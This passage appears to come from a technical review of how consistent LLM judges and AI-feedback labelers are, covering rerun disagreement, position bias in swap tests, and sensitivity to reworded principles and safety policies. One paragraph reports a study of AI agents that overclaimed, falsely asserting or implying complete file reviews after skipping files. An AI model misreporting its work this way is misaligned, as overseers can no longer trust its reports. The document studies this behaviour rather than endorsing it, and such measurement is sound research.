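The 40% figure should be read with care because it covers only comparisons on which the judge wavered. If one of ten runs gives a different answer from the rest, 9 of the 45 possible pairs of runs disagree, so the figure can't be lower than 20% for any wavering comparison. If all possible splits were equally common, it would be about 41%. All four judges had figures between 34% and 40%, and Ayyagari concludes that they differ mainly in how many comparisons they waver on. Haiku wavered on about 19 of 5,000.

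### Why temperature zero doesn't make verdicts repeat

Ten identical prompts can produce different answers even at temperature zero, where greedy decoding should make the answers identical. Ayyagari lists three mechanisms from earlier work that could explain the differences.

Three aspects of how providers run models can change a labeler's answer to a repeated prompt. First, computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Cloud servers process many users' requests together in batches, and the size of a batch can change the order of the additions. Second, some models, known as mixture-of-experts models, send each token through only a few of their many internal sub-networks, and the other requests in the batch can affect which ones. Third, providers spread requests across different versions of their hardware.

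The resulting differences are tiny, so they change the chosen token only when two tokens are almost equally likely. But Ayyagari's judges wrote an explanation before giving a verdict, and changing one word early in the explanation can change the text that follows, including the verdict.

Ayyagari did not test these mechanisms and describes them as hypotheses. The experiment measured only the judges' outputs, obtained through a commercial service. That service may have cached some answers, meaning it stored them and returned them again, which would make a judge look more stable than it is. If it cached answers more often for some models than for others, caching could explain part of the roughly 40-fold gap between Haiku and the least stable results. Gemini also ran with the smallest reasoning budget the service allows, and Ayyagari doesn't know whether a larger budget would make it more or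 less stable.

Yagubyan also repeated the 29 comparisons at temperature zero, with ten trials per pair. The average flip rate fell from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. One pair still had a flip rate of 50% with GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan suggests that the remaining flips come from rounding and batching. But if these trials also randomised the order of the responses, as the main experiment did, position bias could cause the same flips even if the model always gave the same answer to an identical prompt.

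These effects matter less for a labeler that answers immediately and stores its probabilities, as in Bai and colleagues' original pipeline. A rounding difference might move such a labeler's probability from 0.4999 to 0.5001, which would reverse a hard label but barely change a soft one.

Switching off sampling also doesn't make the verdicts more accurate. Haldar and Hockenmaier tested three judges with freely downloadable weights on their own hardware: Llama 3.1 70B, a version of Qwen trained on outputs from DeepSeek-R1, and Qwen 3 32B. The judges decided whether summaries were factually consistent with their source articles. Without sampling, their verdicts became repeatable, but their accuracy against human labels was 58.4%, 69.3% and 79.2%, compared with averages of 59.1%, 69.8% and 79.4% for single runs with sampling. Haldar and Hockenmaier describe this as a trade-off between consistency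 and performance, but each drop is no larger than the standard deviation between sampled runs, so there may be no real loss of accuracy.

### Broad questions and concrete ones

In their main experiment, Haldar and Hockenmaier ran each of the three judges three times on several tasks, at a temperature of 0.6. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha across each judge's three runs.

| Judge | Is the summary factually consistent? | Which chatbot conversation is better? |
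|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (Qwen version) | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 0.79 | 0.56 |

The question about summaries is fairly narrow, and the prompt lists five kinds of error to look for. For most of the chatbot conversations, which came from MT-Bench, the prompt listed "helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity, and level of detail" as criteria without specifying how to weigh them, which left open the same kind of trade-off as a vague principle does. All three judges were less consistent on this broader question, although the two tasks also used different texts and the second allowed ties. Even Qwen 3, the most consistent judge, gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61.3% of the conversations.

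The judges also rated summaries from 1 to 5 for coherence, factual consistency, fluency and relevance. The DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 3 judges agreed with themselves well on coherence and factual consistency, but all three judges had low agreement on fluency. This doesn't fit a simple rule that vaguer criteria produce less stable ratings, since the fluency prompt named concrete features such as grammar, spelling and punctuation. Agreement on fluency may have been low because most of the summaries were about equally fluent, which would lower alpha even if the judges were no noisier than on the other criteria.

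A side result from Ayyagari gives some further evidence that judgments are less stable when questions are underspecified. MT-Bench consists of two-part conversations, in which the user's second message often refers back to the first, for example by asking for a revision. Ayyagari's judges scored each part separately and didn't see the first part when scoring the second. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, the higher-scoring of two models changed between runs 5.4% of the time for first messages and 7.5% for second messages. The other three judges showed the same gap. The missing context is a plausible cause, but the second messages also asked for different things, and the study didn't test the judges with the context restored.

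Stability can be much higher when the question is concrete. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) studied AI agents that had to review large sets of files and report on their work. When an agent had skipped some files, a judge, Claude Opus 4.8, read its report alongside a list of the files the agent had and hadn't opened. The judge decided whether the report admitted the gap, left it out, or falsely claimed a complete review.

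To test the judge, the researchers sampled its verdict eight times on each of 774 reports. All eight verdicts matched on 705 reports (91.1%), and a single verdict matched the majority 97.7% of the time. Of the 69 reports with split verdicts, 43 were split between leaving the gap out and falsely claiming completeness. The difference depends on how one reads the agent's words. An agent that wrote that it had "read all 240" files when it hadn't made a false claim, but one that said it had "cross-checked" them only left the reader to assume it had read them all. So most of the instability came from the distinction that required the most interpretation, even though the categories were clear and the prompt included the relevant facts.

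This judge assessed a single report, not a choice between two responses, and it was probably more capable than most of the judges in the other studies. Its stability therefore can't be credited to the concrete question alone. A judge can also be stable without agreeing with people. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Llama 3 8B gave responses the same score out of 100 in all three runs 97.3% of the time, but its scores correlated only 0.275 with human ratings. The nine human raters agreed closely with one another, so noise in their ratings can't explain the weak correlation.

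### Why the figures differ so widely

Part of the variation comes from the different measures. The table converts each result to run-to-run disagreement.

| Study | What the model decided | Reported result | Run-to-run disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haldar and Hockenmaier (Qwen 3) | Which conversation is better | 61.3% identical in three runs | 26–39% |
| Clifford and colleagues | Which response a principle favours | 80.5% agreement | 19.5% |
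| Yagubyan | Which response is better | 13.6% flip rate | about 14–21% |
| Smyth and colleagues | Whether a report admitted a gap | 91.1% unanimous in eight runs | 3–4% |
| Ayyagari | Which response is better | 0.13–9.71% disagreement | 0.13–9.71% |

Some of these conversions give only a range. For Qwen 3, this is because when three runs don't all match, either two or all three pairs of runs disagree, depending on whether the judge used all three verdicts. The range for Yagubyan comes from the average flip rates of the stable and unstable groups of questions. It ignores ties, which could push the upper end higher. Roughly one in seven is the share of Yagubyan's verdicts that differ from the majority, not the share of evaluations that would change if rerun, as Yagubyan states. Two single runs will disagree at least that often and usually more.

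After conversion, the figures still range from almost zero to more than a quarter. Much of this spread probably comes from the choice of answer pairs. In Ayyagari's pilot with 80 prompts, Claude Haiku 4.5 compared answers from two closely related models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite, and two runs disagreed 2.9% of the time. In the main experiment, which compared answers from ten models with those from an early version of GPT-4, the rate was 0.13%, about 22 times lower. The pilot also used free-text verdicts, while the main experiment required a fixed format, so the pairs may not account for the whole difference. A model's disagreement rate on one set of pairs may still be a poor guide to its rate on another.

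The amount of randomness also varied, with a temperature of 1 in Yagubyan's main experiment, 0.6 in Haldar and Hockenmaier's and 0 in Ayyagari's. Lowering the temperature moderately removes most of the noise on pairs where the judge has a clear preference, but little of it on near-ties. For example, if a judge that answers immediately picks one response with probability 0.9 at a temperature of 1, that probability rises to 0.975 at 0.6, and the chance that two runs disagree falls from 18% to 5%. If the probability is 0.6 at a temperature of 1, it rises only to 0.66, and the chance of disagreement falls from 48% to 45%.

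The studies also held different things fixed between runs. Yagubyan changed the order of the responses, while Ayyagari always showed the reference answer first. Model choice matters too, given the gap between Haiku and Sonnet 4.5, although both models ran through the same cloud service and may behave differently elsewhere.

We can't tell how much of the instability comes from vague instructions. Disagreement was 19.5% in Clifford and colleagues' study and 3–4% in Smyth and colleagues' study, but the studies also differed in their models, texts and kinds of verdict. Clifford and colleagues averaged over all their principles, so the 19.5% covers both rules about bullet points and rules about meaningful resolutions. A cleaner test would give one labeler the same response pairs under a vague principle and a precise one, and repeat each prompt many times.

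## Experiments that swap the order of the two responses

To test whether a labeler favours the response it reads first, researchers show it each pair twice and swap the order the second time. A labeler that judges by content picks the same response both times, so it answers "first" in one call and "second" in the other. If it answers "first" both times, its verdict has followed the position. Repeating the prompt without swapping can't reveal this bias, because the order is the same on every run.

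Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023), in *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, write the requirement as an equation. If *P*(*a*, *b*) is the probability that the labeler prefers *a* when it reads *a* first and *b* second, a labeler without position bias satisfies

*P*(*a*, *b*) = 1 − *P*(*b*, *a*).

Researchers mainly summarise the results with two measures. The *swap rate* is the share of pairs on which the labeler's preferred response changes when the order is swapped. The *net position bias* is the distance between the first position's share of wins and 50%. Suppose a labeler answers "first" in both orders on 15% of pairs and "second" in both orders on 5%. Its swap rate is 20%, but the first position wins only 55% of all calls, a net bias of 5 points. A labeler that is very sensitive to order can even have zero net bias if it favours the first position on some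 pairs and the second on as many others. Without ties, the net bias can't exceed half the swap rate.

When a judge gives graded verdicts, its scores from the two orders can be combined to separate its preference between the responses from its position bias. *The Format is the Filter* (2026) scores verdicts from +2 ("A much better") to −2 ("B much better"). Swapping the order reverses the sign of a preference for a response but not of a preference for a position, so half the sum of the two scores estimates the position bias and half the difference estimates the preference between the responses. A judge that answers "A slightly better" in both orders scores +1 twice, which gives a position bias of 1 and no preference between the responses. The method assumes that the five verdicts are evenly spaced, and it becomes less accurate near the ends of the scale.

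### Training labelers in 2023

Lee and colleagues ran the swap test on three sizes of Google's PaLM 2 model and used the largest and smallest as labelers in their training experiments. Each model compared two summaries of a Reddit post and wrote out its reasoning before choosing one.

| Labeler | Same position chosen in both orders | Position it favoured in those cases | Favoured position's share of all calls |
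|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 Large | 18% | First (94%) | 58% |
| PaLM 2 Small | 21% | Second (91%) | 59% |
| PaLM 2 Extra-Small | 56% | Second (99%) | 77% |

The last column follows from the other two. The smallest model chose the second summary in about 77% of its calls, so position influenced its labels more than content did. Lee and colleagues suggest that larger models judge content more faithfully, but three models from one family are weak evidence for a general rule.

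Chance probably explains little of these figures, because the models wrote their reasoning at temperature zero. The test may understate the problem in an ordinary pipeline, since it used pairs on which human annotators had expressed high confidence. The reward models didn't learn directly from these one-sided verdicts, because the labels were averages over both orders.

### Judges in 2026

More recently, Norman and colleagues tested 17 models as judges instead of as training labelers. They ran each model at temperature zero, three to five times per pair, and switched off or minimised built-in reasoning where they could. They cite earlier studies that found swap rates between 25% and 50%. Many of their judges had much lower rates, but some did not.

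| Judge | Swap rate on MT-Bench | Swap rate on JudgeBench | Kappa with the correct answers on JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.5% | 2.0% | 0.84 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 0.88 |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.4% | 10.5% | 0.61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.2% | 21.9% | 0.58 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.7% | 25.3% | 0.28 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 18.9% | 36.7% | 0.29 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 12.7% | 38.0% | 0.33 |

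The average over all 17 judges was 9.9% on MT-Bench and 17.3% on JudgeBench. MT-Bench records which chatbot conversation people preferred and allows ties, while JudgeBench has 350 pairs from mathematics, coding, creative writing and analysis, labeled for objective correctness. A judge that can't tell which of two solutions is right may find them equally plausible, and then their order can decide the verdict. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 were steadier on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench, probably because they could check the solutions and so had a firm reason to choose one.

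The link between swap rate and accuracy is partly arithmetic. When a judge picks a different answer after a swap, one of its two verdicts must be wrong, so a swap rate of 38% limits accuracy to 81% across both orders. GPT-4o-mini got only 68% right, so it also made many errors that didn't depend on order.

### Repeatable and biased

In a study by Norman and colleagues, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash were the most consistent judges across reruns, with Krippendorff's alphas of 0.992 and 0.988 on MT-Bench. But swapping the order of the two responses changed 18.9% and 12.2% of their verdicts on that benchmark. The researchers call this the "consistency–bias paradox".

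A labeler that always answers "first" without reading either response would give the same verdict on every rerun in a fixed order, so its flip rate, run-to-run disagreement and entropy would all be zero. It would pass any resampling test, even though swapping the responses would always change which one it prefers.

A fixed order can make a labeler that favours one position look accurate. Norman and colleagues found that one standard way of loading RewardBench, a benchmark of paired good and bad responses, puts the good response first in every pair, so a judge that always answered "first" would get every item right. They randomised the order to avoid this.

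The exact size of the bias is uncertain. Norman and colleagues define position bias as how far the first position's win share is from one half, and report 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B on MT-Bench, which would mean one position won 69% of comparisons. But if ties are rare, a swap rate of 18.9% allows a distance of at most about 0.095. The two figures would be consistent if 0.192 were the gap between the two positions' win shares. The favoured position would then have won about 60% of Qwen's comparisons and, by the same reasoning, about 56% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's.

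Claude Haiku 4.5 may be another example. It was by far the steadiest judge in Ayyagari's rerun experiment, which always showed the reference answer first. *BayesJudge* (2026) tested Haiku in both orders on SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries. Haiku chose the second summary in both orders on 794 pairs and the first in both orders on only one. If Haiku had the same lean in Ayyagari's experiment, the lean would have raised the score of every model compared with the reference, and rerunning the prompts couldn't have revealed it. The lean may depend on the texts, however, since Norman and colleagues measured a much smaller one for Haiku on MT-Bench.

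Models differ in which position they favour. GPT-4o-mini also favoured the second summary in *BayesJudge*, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash was close to neutral. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), where judges compared two versions of a chatbot answer containing advertising, most of the eight judges leaned towards version B, but Llama 4 Maverick leaned towards version A. Only GPT-5.4 had no clear lean in either test condition. A developer therefore can't correct for position bias by assuming that all models favour the first response.

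### How much of a swap rate is chance

A raw swap rate includes some chance disagreement. As with any changed prompt, subtracting the disagreement between identical runs leaves the average of (*p* − *q*)².

Norman and colleagues don't make this subtraction, but their data allow a rough version. They report how often a single run matches the majority verdict of its reruns. Two runs can disagree at most twice as often as a single run differs from the majority, so the reported figure gives an upper limit on the noise.

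| Judge and benchmark | Swap rate | Run-to-run disagreement (at most) | Remainder due to order (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B, MT-Bench | 18.9% | 1.0% | 17.9 points |
| MiniMax M2.7, MT-Bench | 18.1% | 11.4% | 6.7 points |
| GPT-4o-mini, JudgeBench | 38.0% | 12.2% | 25.8 points |
| GPT-5.4, JudgeBench | 10.5% | 6.8% | 3.7 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6, JudgeBench | 2.2% | 2.8% | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, JudgeBench | 2.0% | 2.2% | 0 |

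Qwen 3 8B and MiniMax M2.7 have almost the same swap rate on MT-Bench, but nearly all of Qwen's comes from order, while up to 63% of MiniMax's could be noise. On JudgeBench, chance alone could explain the whole swap rate for the two strongest judges. Raw swap rates don't separate order effects from noise, and the distinction matters because resampling can reduce noise but can't remove a consistent bias towards one position.

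*Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (2026) measured how often judges that compare edited images reverse their verdicts when the images are swapped and when the same question is repeated. One judge, qwen3.5, reversed 60.9% of its verdicts after a swap and 10.5% after a repeat. The difference of about 50 points is what we would see if the judge chose by position on half of the pairs and ignored position on the rest.

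Feng, Meng and colleagues split judges' total disagreement into its sources and found that the largest source differed between models. Noise between calls made up 76% of the total for a Qwen model and 88% for GPT-OSS, while order was the largest source for Gemma 3 27B and Claude Haiku 4.5. Adding worked examples to the prompt increased the share of variation that came from order. This may matter for training pipelines, because Bai and colleagues' original labeling prompt contained worked examples, but the experiment covered only judges.

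### Why close pairs are the most sensitive

A simple model shows why the same bias affects close pairs more. Suppose that being first adds a fixed bonus to a response's log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. In the road-trip example, where the swap moved the checklist's probability from 0.7 to 0.5, the bonus is 0.42. The table applies the same bonus to two other pairs.

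| Chance of choosing response 1 without position bias | When response 1 comes first | When it comes second | Does greedy decoding change its verdict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 93% | 85% | No |
| 55% | 65% | 44% | Yes |

At temperature zero, the swap rate in this model is the share of pairs on which the labeler's preference is weaker than the position bonus. The same labeler, with the same bias, can therefore have a low swap rate on one set of pairs and a high one on another that contains more close pairs.

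The best evidence comes from *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025). They collected 650 questions with six answers each, and 13 judges compared every pair of answers in both orders. Models of very different ability wrote the six answers in the easy version, while Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six in the hard version.

| Judge | Verdict changed after a swap, easy version | Verdict changed after a swap, hard version |
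|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 9.8% | 33.1% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14.3% | 43.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 16.4% | 50.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.1% | 57.3% |

The rates rose for all 13 judges and roughly tripled overall. When Qwen3 235B wrote the answers instead of Gemini, one judge's rate on the hard version moved only from 38.8% to 38.6%, so the result wasn't peculiar to Gemini's writing. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) also concludes from earlier work that position bias is strongest when the two responses are close in quality.

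The hard version resembles preference labeling more closely than the easy one does, because one model typically writes both responses, as in the pairs Bai and colleagues built. Swap rates from comparisons between strong and weak models therefore probably understate how often order would change a training label.

These rates also include noise, which close pairs increase too. The judges ran at their default temperatures and could declare ties, and the researchers didn't subtract a baseline from identical reruns, so much of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 25.0% could be chance. But chance alone can't explain the rates of some weaker judges. With three possible verdicts, it can produce a swap rate of at most 67%, and Qwen2.5 7B reached 81.5% on the hard version.

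Ayyagari's pilot seems to show the opposite. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 compared answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite, judging each pair ten times in each order. Haiku's run-to-run disagreement was 2.86% in one order and 2.89% in the other, and Gemini's was 6.2% and 7.6%. The same model won overall in every rerun and both orders. Ayyagari concludes that position bias can be ruled out for this pair of models.

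The pilot rules out only a position bias strong enough to outweigh the difference between the two models, because the overall winner stayed the same when the order was swapped. That result doesn't show how many individual verdicts changed, and each verdict would be a separate label in a training pipeline. Comparing rerun rates within each order is weaker evidence. It shows whether one order is noisier, but a labeler that always picked the first response would also have equal rates (zero in both). Ayyagari acknowledges that a clear difference in quality could hide a position effect on closer pairs, which the pilot didn't test.

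### Broad criteria

A vague principle could worsen position bias by turning more pairs into near-ties. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 judges in seven languages on five broad criteria, such as which response was "more human-like", "less harmful" or "best overall". When the order was swapped, the judges kept their verdict in only 64.8% of comparisons. They chose the first position in both orders in 15.0% and the second in 4.2%. In most of the remaining 16%, the judge must have declared a tie in one order and a winner in the other.

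Position bias was strongest for relevance (completing the user's request) and weakest for naturalness (sounding human). This doesn't fit the idea that vaguer criteria produce more position bias, since naturalness is arguably harder to define than relevance. Near-ties don't explain the difference either, at least as people judged them, because human annotators declared ties about equally often for relevance (43%) and naturalness (38%).

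The safety criterion is the closest to the principles used in AI feedback. Human annotators saw no difference in harmfulness on 94.6% of the pairs. The judges in *PRIMEAPE* could call such pairs a tie, but a labeler must answer (A) or (B), so even a small position bias can decide the label. Bai and colleagues' harm-provoking prompts probably produced fewer pairs with no difference in harmfulness than ordinary questions would.

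Feng, Wang and colleagues tried to make the judging standard more definite by having the judge write one set of criteria for each question and apply it to every pair of answers to that question. This reduced the share of verdicts that changed after a swap by 16.1%, which would turn a rate of 40% into about 34%. They take this as evidence that judges otherwise change their standards from one pair to the next. The improvement is modest, and because the judge wrote the criteria itself, the experiment doesn't show how much a more precise principle from a developer would help.

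## Experiments that reword the principle or the instruction

A developer can show a labeler two responses in both orders and average the results, but can't try every possible wording of a principle. "Choose the response that shows more caution" could instead say "is more careful", "takes fewer risks" or many other phrases, and a developer will normally pick one and keep it for the whole training run. If that phrase biases the labeler toward one response in a pair, it does so on every call, so neither resampling nor swapping the responses will reveal the bias.

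A labeling prompt contains an *instruction*, which sets the task and the form of the answer, and a *principle*, which is the standard the labeler applies. Changing "Answer A or B only" to "Reply with A or B" rewords the instruction, while changing "shows more caution" to "is more careful" rewords the principle. Yagubyan's two templates differed only in the instruction, but their majority verdicts differed in 5 of 20 cases. Of the two most careful experiments on rewording, one changed the instruction and the other changed the principle. Both tested judges rather than labelers that produce training data.

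### Rewording the instruction

For JudgeSense, Bellibatlu and colleagues collected 880 items that people had already labeled and gave them to 25 judges from eight developers. They wrote five instructions for each of four tasks. In the preference task, for example, the judge has to say which response "is better" under one instruction, say which "is of higher quality" under another, and "pick the stronger response" under a third. Each judge sees the same item under two of the five instructions and answers each version twice. The result is the judge's agreement across the two wordings minus its agreement with itself on identical prompts.

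| Task | Judge's answer | Average agreement lost to rewording (points) | Range across judges | Clearly above 2 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How coherent is a summary? | 1 to 5 | 18.1 | 6.2 to 33.2 | Yes |
| Is a statement correct? | Yes or no | 5.7 | 1.2 to 14.0 | Yes |
| Which chatbot response is better? | A or B | 4.5 | 0 to 13.1 | No |
| Which passage is more relevant? | A or B | 3.4 | −0.8 to 11.4 | No |

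The researchers treated a loss of less than two points as too small to matter in practice, a threshold they chose after seeing the first judge's results. They grouped the judges by developer because models from one company share training data and methods, and seven of the 25 judges came from the same company. All four tasks would have passed if the researchers had counted every judge as independent evidence, but after grouping, preference narrowly failed and relevance failed by more.

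The preference task is the closest to producing training labels. Nearly all the judges ran at temperature zero and rarely gave different verdicts on an identical prompt, so a 4.5-point loss means the new wording reversed about one verdict in 22.

Two features of the test probably make that figure lower than it would be in a labeling pipeline. The researchers kept only pairs with at least two votes and a clear majority, and the vote was unanimous on three-quarters of them. This excludes many of the close pairs that a training set would contain. The judges also returned only a letter. If a new wording moves the probability of A from 0.9 to 0.6, a judge at temperature zero still answers "A" and the test records agreement, but a pipeline that stores soft labels would give the reward model a very different target. Bellibatlu and colleagues similarly warn against trusting two-way judgments more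 just because they look stable.

The large loss on coherence comes mostly from the five-point scale, which gives a judge more ways to change its answer. When the researchers merged ratings of 4 and 5 into "high" and the rest into "low", the loss fell from 18.1 points to 7.4. That is still the largest of the four losses, but only about a third larger than the loss on factuality. Losses for a labeler that chooses between two responses should therefore be closer to those in the bottom three rows of the table than to the one in the top row.

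In the preference instructions, "better" is the judge's only standard, so replacing it with "stronger" changes the principle as well as the phrasing. Each pair of instructions was used on a different set of items, so the design can't show which of these substitutions caused the inconsistency.

### Lessons from a withdrawn version

Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew an earlier version of JudgeSense after reviewers found serious faults. Its 75 items came from the researchers' own code, although the paper described them as drawn from public benchmarks. Three other faults could affect any test of rewording.

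One instruction reversed the question in the others by asking whether a response contained factual errors. A judge that understood both versions answered "yes" to one and "no" to the other, and the scoring counted this as inconsistency. The researchers recognised the problem because nearly every judge had the same flip rate, whereas real sensitivity to wording varies between models. Rewording a principle can cause the same scoring error. "Which response is less harmful?" and "Which response is more harmful?" require the same judgment, but the answer letters for one need to be reversed before the two are compared.

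The old version also always showed the correct answer first. Most judges scored 100% for consistency on those tasks, but so would a judge that always answered "A". The new version shows each pair in both orders.

The third fault was a conclusion drawn from three judges, all from one company. The researchers had claimed that the task affects stability more than the choice of judge does. With 25 judges, the task and the choice of judge matter about equally, and the researchers retracted the claim.

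The rebuilt test had new faults at first. Its schedule for assigning instructions to items accidentally matched the schedule for correct answers, so the pair of instructions revealed the correct answer. The researchers found such problems by measuring how well the test could be answered using rules that involve no judgment, such as always answering A or picking the longer response. They recommend reporting the scores of such rules for every benchmark.

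When the researchers gave the preference items to Claude Haiku 4.5 in batches of fifty through an agent harness (software that lets a model act as an agent), its loss from rewording fell from 8.1 points to 1.2. The loss shrank because Haiku's agreement with itself on identical prompts had dropped from 96.5% to 88.1%, and the extra noise hid the effect of wording. A developer who labels pairs in batches would need to run the test in batches too.

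Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused about a quarter of the calls in the relevance task, whose passages were about COVID-19. Of the calls it attempted, 33% produced an unusable answer under one set of instructions and 12% under the other, so part of the measured disagreement was a difference in formatting. Labelers that read harmful conversations may also refuse, and if the wording affects how often they do, it also affects which pairs end up in the training data.

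### Rewording the rule

Weng and colleagues kept the instruction fixed and reworded the written safety policy that their judges used to label an AI agent's recorded actions "safe" or "unsafe". The policy's six criteria include helping with illegal activity, sharing user data without authorization and taking a consequential action that the user did not verify. The 500 records came from ASSEBench and R-Judge, two public collections with human safety labels. One judge read all 500 and the others read subsets of 200 to 300.

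The researchers used a language model to rewrite the policy in three ways that should preserve its meaning. The examples below show how each one changes the clause "The agent must not share private information without verified authorization".

- **Sentence structure:** "Private information must not be shared by the agent unless authorization has been verified."
- **Synonyms:** "The agent is prohibited from disclosing confidential data without confirmed consent."
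- **Exception placement:** The exception moves to the front, so the clause begins "When proper authorization has been verified, sharing of private information is acceptable" and then calls any other sharing a violation.

Three annotators compared each rewrite with the original on six points: how strong the obligation is, which behaviour it covers, what the exceptions are, who has to justify an action, what the default verdict is, and how much risk counts as a violation. A rewrite passed only if all three annotators found all six unchanged. About 97% passed the first time, and the researchers regenerated the rest until they passed. The paper reports 500 annotated pairs, but it also describes separate rewrites for each record, which would mean about 1,500 rewrites of these three kinds. Either many records shared a rewrite or the annotators checked fewer rewrites than the paper implies.

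The table shows each judge's excess flip rate, which already subtracts the disagreement between identical reruns.

| Judge | Sentence structure | Synonyms | Exception placement | All three | Disagreement between identical reruns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.3% | −0.6% | 2.7% | 1.1% | 6.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.5% | 1.1% | 6.4% | 3.6% | 0.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.2% | 0.6% | 9.1% | 3.5% | 5.0% |
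| Gemini 3 Flash | 10.4% | 5.8% | 6.6% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 0.0% | −1.5% | −0.8% | −0.8% | 6.3% |

Weng and colleagues call exception placement the "universal weakness" of the three judges with significant effects. That fits Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, but Gemini 3 Flash was more sensitive to sentence structure than to exception placement. The effect on Haiku and DeepSeek is fairly robust. When the researchers moved the exception, DeepSeek's excess was 9.5% in a repeat of the data collection, 4.1% on a third set of records and 7.2% under a second policy. Haiku's was 5.7%, 4.6% and 1.6%.

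Other figures in the table are less stable. In the repeat collection, Gemini's average over the three rewrites was 3.2% instead of 7.6%. The researchers suggest that providers may have updated their models in the meantime. Gemini also returned many answers that the software couldn't read, and counting them all as flips would raise the original 7.6% to 26.6%. Under the second policy, GPT-5.4-mini went from the smallest average of the four main judges to the largest (6.1%), while Haiku had the smallest (0.5%). A judge's sensitivity to wording therefore depends on the text of the rule, so a developer can't assume that a labeler that is steady under one rule will be steady under another.

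The baseline probably makes the two OpenAI judges look more consistent than they are. For the reason given earlier, Weng and colleagues seem to subtract too much noise, perhaps twice as much as they should. If so, the true excess could be as high as 4.5% for GPT-5.4-mini and 2.4% for GPT-5.6-sol. GPT-5.4-mini's excess on the R-Judge records was −2.9%, with a confidence interval entirely below zero, which suggests that the subtraction removed too much or that the rewritten policies were easier to apply than the original.

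In one record, an agent had republished a copyrighted public-health article on a blog, and the human labels were "safe". DeepSeek-V3.2 answered "safe" in all three runs under the original policy and again after the policy's sentence structure was changed, but it answered "unsafe" when words were replaced with synonyms and when the exception was moved to the front. In its explanation for the version with the exception at the front, it applied the clause about private information to an article that was already public. Weng and colleagues suspect that the prominent mention of authorization led the judge to treat the case as a question about authorization. That is plausible, but a model's explanation isn't reliable evidence of what caused its verdict.

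### Adding irrelevant text

In a separate test, Weng and colleagues kept every word of the policy and added irrelevant notes, such as a version number and a review date. Each judge read 200 records. The verdict changed on 10.5% of them for GPT-5.4-mini, 5.0% for DeepSeek, 3.5% for Haiku and 2.5% for Gemini.

These are raw rates. Subtracting the rerun disagreement from the main experiment leaves about 4 points for GPT-5.4-mini, 3 for Haiku, 1 for Gemini and nothing for DeepSeek. The direction of the changes is better evidence of a real effect. Random changes should go both ways about equally often, but 35 of the 43 went from "safe" to "unsafe". The researchers suggest that official-looking notes make a policy seem stricter. A labeling prompt can easily contain similar text, such as a document title or a version number, which could shift labels even if the principle stays the same.

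### A control that changes the meaning

A judge that ignored the policy would give the same verdict however the policy was worded. To rule this out, Weng and colleagues also wrote a strict and a lenient version of the policy, both covering the same six kinds of behaviour. The strict version forbids sharing any user data unless the user explicitly authorized that exact recipient. The lenient version treats sharing as unsafe only if there is clear evidence that the user had not authorized it, or if it causes significant harm.

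| Judge | Verdicts changed by switching from strict to lenient | Excess flips after "must not" became "should avoid" | Excess flips after the exception moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 70.5% | −2.5% | 9.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 61.5% | 1.0% | 2.7% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59.0% | 1.2% | −0.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 35.0% | 6.1% | 6.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32.0% | 4.9% | 6.4% |

Of the 516 verdicts that changed between the strict and lenient versions of the policy, 515 went from "unsafe" to "safe", as they should, so the judges were clearly using the policy. GPT-5.6-sol had the best combination of results, because its verdicts changed a lot under the lenient policy but not measurably under rewrites with the same meaning.

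In Weng and colleagues' main comparison, the lenient policy changed 32% to 71% of verdicts, while rewrites that kept the meaning changed at most about 10%. This doesn't support their conclusion that judges respond to real and meaningless policy changes with "comparable strength". But the lenient policy was a blunt change, telling judges to lean towards "safe" in borderline cases, while the strict one told them to answer "unsafe" when in doubt.

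The claim holds up better for subtle changes, which the last two columns compare. Replacing "must not" with "should avoid" weakens the rule, and moving an exception shouldn't change its meaning, but all four smaller judges changed more verdicts when the exception moved. This is the more worrying result for a developer who edits a principle carefully, because a small intended change may change fewer verdicts than an accidental one.

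Other judges usually keep the same verdict even when a criterion is reversed. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports a test on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a benchmark that grades answers to health questions against written criteria. The researchers reversed each criterion and kept the conversation and the response the same, so every verdict should have reversed too. Only 16.8% did for responses written by Gemma, and 32.2% for those written by LLaMA. A small model, Mistral-7B, wrote the reversed criteria, and some may have been faulty despite a manual check, but that is unlikely to explain most of the failures. Such a judge would probably look very consistent when a criterion is reworded without changing its meaning, because the criterion has so little effect on its verdicts.

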